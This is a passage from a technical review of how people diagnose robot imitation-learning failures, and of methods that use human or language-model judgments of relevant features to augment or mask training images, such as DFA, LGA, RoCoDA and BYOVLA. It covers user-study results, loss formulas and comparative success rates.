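*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a different display, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influence the next action. Towers and colleagues trained agents in the game Ms. Pacman to pursue four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly, then asked 100 people which goal an agent had. With a saliency map, people were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For all four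 goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if the network relies on the features that the person thinks matter for the goal. A policy that relies on an irrelevant feature doesn't meet that condition. Viewers of the mask had an easier task, since they only had to tell two kinds of failure apart, and the policy had been built to produce the failure they saw.

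Accuracy was 28.7% with a written description of the agent's next action, little better than with the saliency map, and 34.9% with a summary of the rewards the agent expected. It was 53% among people who watched a video of the agent acting in a similar situation. Text helped in the office study but hardly at all here, where a description such as "The agent moves left" gives very little information about why. The medium therefore seems to matter less than whether the explanation contains the fact the person lacks.

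### Can people predict the next failure?

In the studies where explanations helped most, people could see the explanation while they answered. That is enough for DFA, which produces a new counterfactual for each failure. But an owner would also like to know whether the robot will drop a wine glass before handing it one.

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) tested whether people could apply what they learned from explained crashes to unexplained ones. Sixty people saw ten crashes in a driving simulator, each with an explanation, and then nine without. Half were shown an alternative sequence of actions that would have avoided the crash, and the other half were only shown which action could have been changed. On the unexplained crashes, the two groups identified the right action to change about equally often (42.59% and 42.22%) and were about equally likely to say correctly what the car should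 have done instead (17.03% and 18.5%).

The experiment suggests that the counterfactual part of the explanation added nothing that people could apply to a new crash. Both groups had some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. Gajcin and Dusparic think the task may have been too complex, because participants had to link a chain of actions to its outcome.

*RACCER* (2023), an earlier study by the same two researchers, had a better result with a simpler task. In it, 153 people saw counterfactuals from one of two methods, then predicted an agent's action in ten new situations without any explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals designed for reinforcement learning predicted better than those who saw an earlier kind. People can therefore learn something general from counterfactuals, at least about single actions, although the study had no group that saw none.

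Showing people a wrong run and asking them to correct it, a method teachers use with pupils, has not helped so far. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots choose their routes. Some saw a mistaken route, explained the mistake and corrected it. They predicted the robots' routes no better than the others on a test straight afterwards, and the groups did not differ significantly among the 30 people who returned a day or so later. Narayan interprets the trends between the two tests as a sign of better memory, but the trends were not significant (p = .59 for correct routes), and with 8 to 12 people returning per group, the study could have detected only a large effect. The mistaken routes also came from earlier participants' misunderstandings, not from failures of the robot.

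Text explanations did help people predict an agent's next actions more accurately in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Using only the agent's observed behaviour, the method approximates its policy with a decision tree, and a language model then describes the branch that applies to the current situation. People found these explanations as helpful as ones written by an expert.

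### Feeling sure

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Among the drivers in Gajcin and Dusparic's study, the group that saw counterfactuals reported significantly more confidence than the other group but was no more accurate. In the Ms. Pacman study, people who read the description of the next action and said they were very confident were right 20.8% of the time, which is below chance. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not track their accuracy either.

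Participants' preferences are no better a guide to which help works. In Merker and colleagues' study, five of the twelve participants liked watching the robot's own attempt best, although watching had not improved their teaching. The same number preferred hearing the feature named. One participant who preferred watching found it easier to make a small correction to an existing movement than to start from scratch.

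In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) used real results from general-purpose robot policies. They showed 112 people combinations of success rates and short descriptions of how the robot had failed, for the requested task or a similar one. Each piece of information made people feel better equipped to judge the robot, and success rates had the larger effect. But the study didn't measure whether people's predictions were right. The failure descriptions also deliberately left out causes. "It grasped the can and then stopped" is useful to someone deciding whether to stand nearby, but it doesn't help anyone find the feature responsible.

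Users' confidence is a particular problem if the explanation is false. Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople struggle to spot invented facts in explanations written by language models. The equivalent error in DFA would be a counterfactual that points to the wrong feature. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Merker and colleagues measured how often people catch a wrong diagnosis.

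## How does the identified feature become new training data?

Once the owner has said that a mug's material should not matter, the program uses *targeted data augmentation* to turn one demonstration into many. It takes the run in which the owner fetched the glass mug and, for each material on its list, edits every image so that the mug appears in that material, leaving the recorded actions unchanged. The policy then trains on all the copies, in which ceramic, metal and glass mugs are paired with the same movement.

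Suppose the concept has $m$ instantiations and the demonstration has $T$ steps. Write $\tilde s_t^{(k)}$ for the image at step $t$ redrawn with the $k$-th instantiation, and $a_t^h$ for the person's action at that step. With the squared-error loss of ordinary imitation learning, fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\pi(\tilde s_t^{(k)})-a_t^h\big\|_2^2 .$$

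Each action is now paired with $m$ different images, so the loss reaches zero only if the policy outputs that action for all of them. It cannot do so while its output depends on the material.

Peng and colleagues always add the person's own demonstration to the training set, but add the copies only if the person says the feature is irrelevant. The demonstration already covers the glass mug, so the copies prepare the robot for mugs the owner hasn't bought yet. "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs," Andi Peng said in MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*.

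In VIMA, with its 29 shapes and 81 colours, a user who says that the moved object's colour is irrelevant gets 81 versions of one demonstration, the original and 80 copies. Varying the shape and colour of both the object and its goal would give

$$(29\times81)^2 = 2349^2 = 5{,}517{,}801$$

versions, and one distractor that may or may not be present would raise that to about 13 billion.

These totals overstate the saving, because nobody has to generate every combination. A random sample of 81 scenes would contain about 51 of the 81 colours for the moved object. But each random copy also changes the object's shape and both features of the goal. The policy has to learn to ignore four features from the same number of examples that would have taught it to ignore one, and the user may not want it to ignore all four.

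### What the fine-tuning comparison measured

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to vary:

- With no human feedback, the program varied all the concepts at random.
- For unaided users, it varied the correct concept as often as people who had seen only the failed run had named it, and chose at random the rest of the time.
- For users with counterfactuals, it did the same at the higher rate those users had achieved.
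- With perfect feedback, it always varied the correct concept.

For each test task, they scored the fine-tuned policy on 10 tasks sampled from the goal the user was supposed to have. More accurate feedback led to better performance, but they don't quantify the gaps in the text.

No participant's answer ever reached a robot. Human accuracy entered the experiment as a rate, which has a consequence that is easy to miss. Let $q$ be the share of correct answers, and let $S_{\text{perfect}}$ and $S_{\text{random}}$ be the average scores under perfect feedback and random augmentation. If "at random" means the same thing in every condition, the expected score of a group of users is

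$$S(q)=q\,S_{\text{perfect}}+(1-q)\,S_{\text{random}}.$$

If, to use invented numbers, perfect feedback scored 80% and random augmentation 30%, users who are right 40% of the time would score 50%, and users who are right 90% of the time would score 75%. Apart from sampling noise, both human results can be calculated from the accuracy study and the scores for perfect feedback and random augmentation. The fine-tuning experiment therefore adds one finding, that varying the correct concept works better than varying everything at random.

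A person's wrong diagnosis would probably do more harm than random augmentation, which may happen to vary the right concept. Someone who wrongly blames the goal's colour tells the program to vary that colour and leave the true cause alone.

The comparison also covered only tasks with broad goals, where the changed feature was irrelevant, so it left out the harm done when users with narrow goals wrongly accept a counterfactual. Everything ran in simulation, and users could give only coarse answers. They could make the policy ignore one colour or all colours, but could not accept blue and green while refusing red.

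### When the recorded actions no longer fit

Painting a mug blue does not change how a robot should grasp it, but replacing it with a wine glass does, and a marble mug is heavier than a ceramic one. An owner who says that material is irrelevant means that the robot should fetch the mug whatever it is made of, but she has not said that the same grip will work. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by assuming that the glass mug is about the same size and shape as the ceramic ones. VIMA's pick-and-place instructions usually still work when an object's shape changes, but the actions of a policy that controls individual fingers may not.

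Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *RoCoDA*, give the distinction a formal statement. Let $g$ be a change to the scene $s$. A policy is *invariant* to $g$ if its action stays the same, and *equivariant* if its action changes along with the scene:

$$\text{invariant: } \pi(g\cdot s)=\pi(s), \qquad \text{equivariant: } \pi(g\cdot s)=g\cdot\pi(s).$$

Colour usually calls for invariance and position for equivariance. Suppose a mug stands 30 cm from the robot and the gripper closes at 28 cm. If the program moves the mug to 42 cm in the image and copies the old action, it teaches the robot to close its gripper 12 cm short. The correct action is 40 cm, which preserves the gripper's position relative to the mug. With rotations included, the rule is

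$$T'_{\text{gripper}} = T'_{\text{object}}\,T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{gripper}},$$

where each $T$ is a matrix holding a position and an orientation, and the primes mark the new scene.

MimicGen, a 2023 program that RoCoDA builds on, uses this rule to turn a few demonstrations into hundreds. Both programs add a short connecting movement at the start and keep only the runs that succeed in a simulator. DFA does not test its recoloured copies this way, on the assumption that the old actions still work. According to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), Mitrano and Berenson build the physical limits into the edit itself, choosing how the objects move by solving an optimisation problem that preserves the constraints of the manipulation.

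Neither rule covers a change in weight or surface. A heavier mug needs a firmer grip, but the edited picture doesn't show how much firmer. Training data for these changes must come from a physics simulator or another demonstration.

### Choosing what to vary without asking the user

Some methods work out from the recordings which parts of a scene they can change. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, present one called CAIAC, which looks for objects that the robot's actions do not affect. They train a network to predict each object's next state, then compute for object $j$ in situation $s$

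$$C^j(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(S'_j\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P(S'_j\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The first distribution is the prediction for one particular action $a$, the second is the prediction averaged over many actions, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart they are. While the robot is handling the kettle, the microwave's next state is the same whatever the robot does, so the microwave's score is about zero. When an object's score is below a threshold, the program replaces the object's state with its state from another recording in which the robot was also not affecting it.

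In one simulated kitchen, a sliding cabinet was open in every microwave demonstration and closed in every kettle demonstration. Without augmentation, the robot failed to open the microwave when the cabinet was closed. With augmentation that swapped the cabinet's states, it opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle. Armengol Urpí and colleagues also tested a wider set of kitchen tasks with the other fixtures in unfamiliar states. Augmentation raised success from 7% to 81% for the kettle and from 1% to 75% for the microwave. Success reached only 13% for a burner and 14% for the sliding cabinet, and the robot almost never succeeded with the light switch or the hinged cabinet. The researchers suspect that the recordings lack examples of some of these tasks from the robot's starting pose, and swapping objects cannot supply the missing movements.

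The method assumes that objects rarely affect one another, which suits a kitchen of separate appliances better than a stack of plates. It also treats objects the robot isn't affecting as if they shouldn't affect the robot. For example, while the gripper is on its way to a cup, it has not yet touched the cup, so a program could replace it with a cup elsewhere on the table. The result would be a physically accurate record of a robot reaching for an empty spot. Reinforcement learning can use such a record because it learns what actions lead to, but imitation learning would copy the mistake. Similarly, a robot can't change whether a child is standing by the stove, but its owner wants the child's presence to affect what the robot does.

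RoCoDA combines three kinds of augmentation. It moves the object the robot is handling and adjusts the actions to match. It then replaces the states of unrelated objects with states from other demonstrations at the same stage of the task, where a new stage begins each time the gripper opens or closes. Finally, it crops and recolours the images and adds noise to the robot's readings. Ameperosa and colleagues tested the augmentations separately in simulation, averaging results over three training runs.

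| Training data | Stack three blocks | Assemble three pieces | Load a coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| MimicGen | 57.0% | 9.3% | 44.3% |
| RoCoDA, moved objects only | 58.7% | 11.3% | 45.0% |
| Moved and swapped objects | 69.3% | 13.7% | 47.0% |
| Full RoCoDA | 71.3% | 15.7% | 49.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from moving objects and adjusting the actions. Swapping unrelated objects adds about 11 points in block stacking and 2 in each of the other tasks. In block stacking, swapping also helped more when there was less data. It raised success from 10% to 30% with 200 demonstrations, but only from 63% to 70% with 1,000.

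In a separate test with unfamiliar distractors, RoCoDA had almost no room to improve on MimicGen, which succeeded 99% of the time. A policy trained without augmentation succeeded 22.3% of the time.

In RoCoDA, the researchers decide which features matter from their own knowledge of the task, whereas DFA asks its user. For example, Ameperosa and colleagues turned off random recolouring for the block-stacking task because the robot had to stack the blocks in a fixed colour order.

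### Generated images

Two systems used image generators to redraw the scenes in real robot data in 2023. For one of them, *GenAug*, Chen, Kiami and colleagues started with 10 demonstrations in one simple setting. They marked the object and its target by hand, then had a text-to-image model repaint them in new colours and materials, add distractors or replace the background. They report a 40% improvement in generalisation to new scenes and objects. They also warn that such a model produces no new actions, and that a careless edit can make the recorded actions wrong. To prevent this, GenAug discards any distractor whose outline overlaps the object or the target. It can replace a basket with a bucket because the robot picks things up from above with a suction cup, which touches both in much the same place.

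The other system was ROSIE, by Tianhe Yu, Ted Xiao and others. Peng and colleagues call this line of work complementary to theirs because it improves the editing but leaves designers to choose which features to edit.

*CRAFT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a video generator with a simulator. To change the colour, light or background, it keeps the movement and redraws the video. To change an object's position, it computes a new movement, checks in the simulator that the movement succeeds, and only then generates the video. The generator uses outlines of the robot and the objects from the simulation, which fix the motion but let the appearance vary.

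Other systems change the surroundings. In *RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a person draws boxes around the task-relevant objects in one image per task. Software then finds those objects in the remaining recordings and pastes them and the robot onto generated backgrounds. In tests on three real robots that combined unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and distractors, policies trained with RoboAug had average success rates of 47%, 60% and 67%, compared with 31%, 34% and 42% for GenAug and 9%, 16% and 19% for policies trained without augmentation. Some of RoboAug's lead comes from an extra training objective that directs the network's attention to the marked objects. More accurate marking would still help, since perfect outlines raised success from 68% to 75% on two of the tasks.

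In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) generated the surroundings once and projected them into every frame from each camera's position to keep the views consistent between cameras. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, a large pretrained policy, to put a cup on a saucer, fold a towel and put a flower in a vase.

| Training data, 30,000 steps | Original setting | New distractors | New table surface |
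|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half real, half augmented | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| All real, plus twice as much augmented | 68.0% | 50.7% | 58.7% |

Pretraining on very diverse data had not removed the sensitivity to irrelevant objects. Replacing half the recordings with edited ones helped in every setting without increasing the amount of data. Adding many more edited recordings helped against distractors but lowered success in the other two settings. Tandon and colleagues note that the policy trained on this larger set also had a longer training schedule, so the amount of augmentation may not explain its results.

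Other studies have also found limits to how much added data helps. *RoboEngine* (2025) reports that gains in a towel-folding test level off as the number of generated demonstrations grows. *RESample* (2025), which adds recoveries from the policy's own errors instead of edited images, works best when those recoveries make up 20% of the training set.

Tandon and colleagues also tried a much cruder edit, corrupting everything outside the robot and the task objects with noise or similar distortions. The resulting policy succeeded 52.0% of the time with new distractors, against 53.3% for RoboEngine's generated backgrounds, and did better than RoboEngine in the other two settings. Augmentron beat both, with 66.0% against distractors, but it was trained on a larger set. The small differences mean little because Tandon and colleagues trained each policy only once. Still, if noise works about as well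 as generated backgrounds, much of the benefit may come from knowing which parts of the image to leave unchanged.

### What a person's answer is worth

The best evidence for choosing the right feature comes from a study that involved no users. Wang (2025), in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, trained simulated robots on data that varied one factor at a time, then tested them with each factor changed. The figures below are average success rates over six tasks. The last two columns give the best and worst results among policies whose training data varied a different factor.

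| What changed in the test | No added variation | Same factor varied | Best other factor | Worst other factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 25% | 77% | 30% | 16% |
| Lighting | 56% | 76% | 63% | 28% |
| Table texture | 12% | 75% | 20% | 8% |
| Table height | 50% | 73% | 56% | 17% |

Varying the right factor always brought the success rate to between 73% and 77%. Varying the wrong one never raised it by more than 8 points, and in 8 of the 16 combinations it was worse than adding nothing. Wang concludes that the different kinds of variation reinforce one another, but these results hardly support that. A user who names the wrong feature could therefore worsen the robot's performance as well as waste computing time. The table does not include a policy trained with all the factors varied together, which is the obvious alternative to asking a user which factor matters.

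In an experiment on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues tried to break the link between camera viewpoint and instruction by using an image generator to redraw each set of recordings from the other viewpoint. Success on the swapped pairs rose from 20% to 55%, a smaller gain than they got from real demonstrations with a third object. They knew to vary the viewpoint because they had created the correlation themselves. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot identify which shortcut a policy uses if it was trained on a large mixed dataset.

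A program can vary the background without asking a person, whose answer may add little because few owners want a robot's grasp to depend on the wallpaper. But RoboAug and Augmentron leave the pixels of the task objects unchanged, so neither would teach a robot that mugs can be glass. GenAug does repaint the objects, which assumes that their colour and material never matter. Users disagree most about the object itself, so the right way to augment it depends on the user.

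In the earlier example, a robot on a line has a blue square at +3 and a red circle at −3. One owner wants squares and another wants blue things, and both demonstrate a move to +3. Suppose a program swaps the two colours and keeps the demonstrated action. The rule "go to the square" still leads to +3 and has no error, but "go to blue" now leads to −3 and has a squared error of $(-3-3)^2=36$. The new copy removes a shortcut for the first owner but penalises the correct rule for the second, and more data made the same way won't reveal the mistake.

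DFA's fine-tuning comparison left out goals like the second owner's, so it could not measure this benefit. A better test would fine-tune a separate policy on each participant's actual answer, right or wrong. It would compare these with policies trained on the same number of copies that varied everything, only the surroundings, or whatever a language model judged irrelevant. Each policy would then be tested on both "fetch any mug" and "fetch the blue mug", with mugs of other colours on the table. If the person's answer matters, the policy trained on copies that varied everything should match the policies trained on people's answers on the first request and fail on the second. If it matches them on both, the answer saves only computing, and that saving is shrinking. On a machine with eight graphics processors, Augmentron edited half an hour of recordings from four cameras in 28 minutes.

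## Can a language model decide in advance which features matter?

DFA involves a person only after the robot has failed. Language-Guided Abstraction (LGA) instead uses a language model before training begins. The user describes the task in a sentence, the model picks the features that matter for it, and a program removes everything else from the training images. Each simplified image is called a *state abstraction*. Andi Peng, the first author of the DFA paper, developed LGA with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, and they presented it in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*.

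### From an instruction to a mask

Suppose the instruction is "bring me something that holds water", and the simulated VIMA table has a striped bowl on the left and a red heart on the right. LGA works in three steps.

1. *Textualization.* A program turns the image into a list of objects in words, along with the pixels each one covers: a bowl with green and blue stripes on the left, a red heart on the right.
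2. *Feature abstraction.* The program gives GPT-4 the instruction and asks, for one object type or colour at a time, whether the target could have it. With VIMA's 29 shapes and 81 colours, that makes 110 yes-or-no questions. For this instruction the list should come out as pan, bowl and container, in any colour, which covers 243 of the 2,349 possible objects.
3. *Instantiation.* An image editor sets every pixel of a matching object to 1 and every other pixel to 0. The policy trains on this mask.

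If the image were a strip of six pixels, with the bowl on the first two and the heart on the last two, the mask would be 1 1 0 0 0 0. If a later scene has the heart on the left and a pink pan on the right, the mask is 0 0 0 0 1 1. A policy that has learned to reach for the ones will pick up the pan, even if it never trained on anything pink. In a full-size image, the pan's outline would still differ from the bowl's, but the mask contains no colour.

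Ordinary goal-conditioned cloning gives the policy the whole image $s$ and the instruction $\ell$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{GCBC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\ell)\sim D}\left[\,\|\pi(s,\ell)-a\|_2^2\,\right].$$

LGA puts the three steps, written as a function $\hat f$, between the image and the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LGA} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\ell)\sim D}\left[\,\|\pi(\hat f(s,\ell))-a\|_2^2\,\right].$$

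The policy no longer receives the instruction, which is used only to choose which pixels to keep. This matters most when all the demonstrations share one instruction. In the first loss, $\ell$ is then constant, so it doesn't help the policy learn to go to the bowl rather than to any striped object. In the second loss, the same instruction has already been used to remove the stripes from the image.

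### The simulated experiments

The researchers tested LGA on 13 scenarios in VIMA. In nine the robot had to pick up an object and place it, in two it had to rotate one, and in two it had to sweep one along without touching another. The instructions ranged from "bring me the red heart" to "bring me a consonant with a warm color on it". For each scenario they trained policies from scratch on 10 to 50 demonstrations by a scripted expert and tested them on 20 new scenes. Three of the researchers had listed the objects and colours that satisfied each instruction, and the test scenes came from those lists.

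The paper compared LGA with two kinds of goal-conditioned cloning. One trained on five noisy copies of each demonstration, a standard way to make a policy less brittle. The other also received a segmentation of the scene, which marks where the objects are but not which of them matter. LGA beat both at every number of demonstrations, and did about as well as a version in which people edited GPT-4's list. The paper gives the success rates only in a chart. Each scenario had only 20 test scenes, which gives a standard error of about 11 points at a 50% success rate, so the average over all 13 scenarios is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

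The benefit may not come from the mask alone, because the researchers also used the list to generate the training scenes, drawing each target at random from the objects and colours on it. A good list therefore gave the policy well-chosen variety in training as well as a clean input, and the main comparison cannot separate the two effects.

GPT-4's lists contained errors. For a vowel with multiple colours, it accepted plain yellow and plain dark green. It also accepted dark purple swirls but rejected purple ones, an inconsistency to expect when each colour is a separate question. For "something to drink water out of", it listed the bowl and the container but omitted the pan, which was on the researchers' list. If a third of the test scenes contain a pan, a third of the masks are blank. In those scenes the policy must guess which of four positions the pan is in, and will be right at most a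 quarter of the time. Even a policy that never fails on bowls and containers could succeed in at most 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 75%, of the scenes.

Yet many people would agree with GPT-4 about drinking from a pan. The researchers' list of consonants left out the letter T, which GPT-4 had included. The test scenes measure agreement with three particular people.

A second experiment tested robustness to distribution shift in four of the scenarios. The policies were trained on 50 demonstrations with a few colours, such as red and blue, then tested with new colours, such as pink, or an added distractor. LGA did better than cloning with noisy copies. This is nearly guaranteed if the list of relevant features is right, since a pink heart and a red heart of the same shape produce identical masks. A more informative comparison used a variant that received the list as text, without the mask. It did worse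 than the versions with a mask, so a list of the features is not enough if the policy can't locate them in the image.

Another variant, which received both the mask and the original image, also beat cloning. The main text presents this variant as a departure from standard LGA, but the appendix describes standard LGA as having the same two inputs, so it is unclear how much the results depend on removing anything from the image.

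The third experiment used ambiguous instructions. Policies were trained on scenes with either a tomato or an apple and tested on scenes with both. When the instruction was "bring me a tomato", the mask left only the tomato, so the choice was made before the policy acted. The policies also had to handle "bring me a fruit", which they had not seen in training. This is the harder test, because a mask with two highlighted fruits is also unlike anything in the training data. LGA again did better than cloning on average.

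### Editing the model's list

Eighteen people aged 22 to 44 from the MIT community also wrote feature lists. In one condition, they started from scratch and typed or pasted the relevant shapes and colours into a file. In the other, the file already contained GPT-4's answers, which they could accept or change. Everyone did both, and half started with each.

Starting from GPT-4's list took significantly less time (p < .001), though some of the time saved was data entry. "Bring me the heart" allows all 81 colours, so a participant without the model's list had to enter 81 names, and a "select all" button would have saved much of the work. The study gives weaker evidence on whether people improve the list. Policies did about as well with unedited lists as with edited ones, which could mean that GPT-4's errors rarely mattered or that people left them in. The researchers still recommend having people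 edit the list for high-stakes decisions and for users with individual preferences.

### One demonstration on a real robot

The researchers also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A person steered it once through bringing a fruit from a table to someone and once through throwing a drink into a recycling bin. One model outlined the objects in the front camera's image and another named them. The researchers then changed the target, for example from a soda can to a water bottle, and added distractors such as brushes and drills.

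They report that the robot completed both tasks "consistently" but give no success rate. Most failures came from captioning, when the software outlined an object but could not name it properly. The main experiments, in VIMA, did not have this source of error because the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names.

It is hard to tell what the policy learned from one demonstration. A network that replays the recorded movements regardless of the image would have zero loss on a single example. The paper describes changing the target object and the distractors, but not moving the target, which would expose such a network.

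LGA also assumes that the relevant features are visible in a single scene, that software can outline them, and that words can describe them. Relative position is difficult to capture this way. In one user study task, the correct object was a letter or, if there were several, the one earliest in the alphabet. An E is wrong if there is also an A on the table, and a fixed list of shapes and colours cannot express that rule. Such a list also can't include a preference that the user never put into words.

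### What a wrong list costs

A mask and DFA's augmentation are both meant to stop a policy's actions from depending on an irrelevant feature such as colour. The mask removes colour from the input, so the policy cannot depend on it, even for colours that no demonstration contained. Augmentation leaves colour in the input, so the policy learns to ignore it only approximately, and mainly for the colours in the augmented copies. However, a policy trained with augmentation can learn to use colour again from new demonstrations, while a masked policy cannot until someone changes the mask.

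With either method, wrongly keeping an irrelevant feature leaves the shortcut in place, but dropping a relevant one does more damage. Suppose the robot should go to +3 when a light is green and to −3 when it is red, and the two cases are equally common. If a mask hides the light, both cases produce the same image. The action with the lowest average squared error is then 0, which is always off by 3 and has a loss of 9. Recolouring the light at random has the same result, because each colour then appears equally often with each action.

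In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) tested a similar case in a simulated kitchen. A green stove light meant that the robot should take the pot off the stove, and a red light meant that it should put butter in the pot. A policy trained with random recolouring of the whole image succeeded in 25% of runs with a green light and 19% with a red light. Their own policy, trained with recolouring of the task objects but not the background, succeeded in 88% and 71%. The two policies also had different visual networks, so the difference in recolouring may not explain the whole gap.

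They also compared ways of using a mask, with 100 demonstrations per task. One policy received only the three-dimensional points belonging to the task objects and the robot's arm. A second received the full image. A third received the full image plus a learned marker, added inside the network at the places the mask highlighted, so the mask guided the policy without hiding any of the image.

| What the policy received | Place a cube | Put a can away, clear path | Put a can away, obstacle |
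|---|---|---|---|
| Task objects and arm only | 85% | 84% | 7% |
| Full image | 41% | 82% | 75% |
| Full image with task objects marked | 54% | 86% | 83% |

Nobody had listed the obstacle as something to keep, and the policy's success rate collapsed without it. In the cube task, by contrast, nothing outside the mask mattered, and the policy that received the least input did best by a wide margin. Marking the objects is safer when the list may be incomplete, but it loses some of the benefit when the list is right.

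Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had a language model produce the list and compared deletion with a gentler alternative, as they describe in *Masked IRL* (2025). Their robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and learns a reward function from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "stay away from the laptop". A list of 19 numbers describes the scene, and GPT-4o marks each as relevant ($m_j=1$) or not ($m_j=0$). Deletion sets the irrelevant numbers to zero. The alternative keeps them and adds a penalty to the training loss:

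$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big|.$$

Here $\tau$ is a demonstration, $r$ is the learned reward and $s^{(j)}$ is the scene $s$ with random noise added to number $j$. The penalty, which works like augmentation, grows when noise in a number marked irrelevant changes the reward. Because the penalty is only one term in the loss, the demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken mark.

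With perfect masks, both methods beat a model that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly and fell further behind as the number of demonstrations grew. On average, deletion needed up to 33% more demonstrations than the penalty to perform equally well, and the model without a mask needed 4.7 times as many.

Hwang and colleagues think deletion did poorly because it removed relevant numbers. Their measurements of the masks only partly support this. For clear instructions about a single feature, GPT-4o kept every relevant number, and about 21% of what it kept was irrelevant. Keeping irrelevant numbers should do deletion little harm. With vague instructions such as "stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and 47% of what it kept was irrelevant. The comparison also included preferences that combined several features, and the masks for these may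 have been worse than those for single features. On a real arm, the penalty reduced the model's regret (how far its chosen movement fell short of the best one) by 59% with perfect masks and by 45% with GPT-4o's, compared with the model that had no mask. GPT-4o's mistakes account for the difference between those two figures.

Training can also teach a policy both what to ignore and what to respond to. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) describes a method that creates two edited versions of each scene, one without distractors and with a new background, and one in which the target has moved. It trains the policy to keep its actions the same in the first version and change them in the second. A policy that ignored everything would meet the first requirement but not the second.

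Masks and augmentation also differ in when an error takes effect. Augmentron uses a language model to turn the task description into a list of objects to protect, and repaints the rest. If the model omits the saucer in "put the cup on the saucer", Augmentron repaints the saucer in some training images, but the policy also trains on real recordings and receives the unaltered image when it runs. If the same omission causes a mask to hide the saucer at run time, the robot cannot see where to put the cup.

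### Editing what a large policy sees

Vision-language-action models are large pretrained policies that act on images and written instructions. They learned from ordinary camera images, so a mostly black masked image is itself a distribution shift. One solution is to train the policy further on masked images.

*PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) did this with a smaller model that handles images and text. Every 25 to 32 steps, the model predicts a path for the gripper and the points that matter. A program draws the path on the image and blacks out everything except small squares around the points. On a real arm, with unfamiliar objects and clutter, this made $\pi_0$ succeed 2.5 times as often and a much smaller policy 3.4 times as often. The paper's headline figure, a 41-fold improvement for a policy trained only in simulation, starts from a success rate of at most 2.4%.

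In a simulated block-stacking test, the same kind of policy succeeded 33.5% of the time with neither aid, 52.8% with the path, 65.6% with the mask and 73.6% with both. On the real arm, success depended on the quality of the mask. *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (2025) presents a simpler method that finds the gripper and the task objects with an off-the-shelf object detector and places them on a plain background. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with both policies on that arm, it did not improve overall success, because the detector often chose the wrong objects in clutter and almost never found the gripper.

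PEEK's model learned what matters from robot videos. A program labeled the training data by tracking points through each video and marking as relevant those that moved and the places where they ended up. This method treats everything else as irrelevant, which is debatable because a stove light doesn't move, and neither does an obstacle that the robot avoids. Masks learned this way will tend to omit the things that mattered in Qi and Yang's tests. The predicted path may compensate when the mask omits an obstacle, since the model that draws the path receives the whole image.

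The alternative to further training is to edit the camera image while the robot works, and to edit as little as possible. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, introduced a method of this kind called BYOVLA. GPT-4o first lists the regions of the image that are irrelevant to the instruction. A program then blurs each listed object, or adds noise to each listed background region, and measures how far the policy's commands shift:

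$$\Delta(r)=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|a_t^{k}-\tilde a_t^{k}\big\|_2,$$

where $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the commanded movements without and with the change to region $r$, $T$ is the number of steps the policy plans at once, and $K$ is the number of times the program samples the plan, since some policies choose their actions partly at random. If an object shifts the commands by at least 2 mm, or a background region by at least 1 mm, the program paints the object out or recolours the background. Otherwise it leaves the region alone.

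BYOVLA thus automates both parts of the diagnosis. The probe finds which regions affect the policy, much as DFA's edited scenes do, and GPT-4o judges whether they should, a judgment the user makes in DFA. However, the probe measures only whether an edit changes the action, not whether it makes the robot succeed.

On a real arm, five stray objects reduced the success rate of a policy called Octo by 40 percentage points on the task of putting a carrot on a plate. BYOVLA restored the original rate of 67%. Skipping the probe and painting out everything GPT-4o had listed did not restore it. In one example, the robot succeeded after BYOVLA removed a towel, an orange and a donut, but failed when the program also removed a knife and a cup. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo had trained on cluttered scenes, so an empty counter was unfamiliar. Replacing the probe with a map of what the network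 attends to worked less well, because the map missed most of the objects that disturbed the policy.

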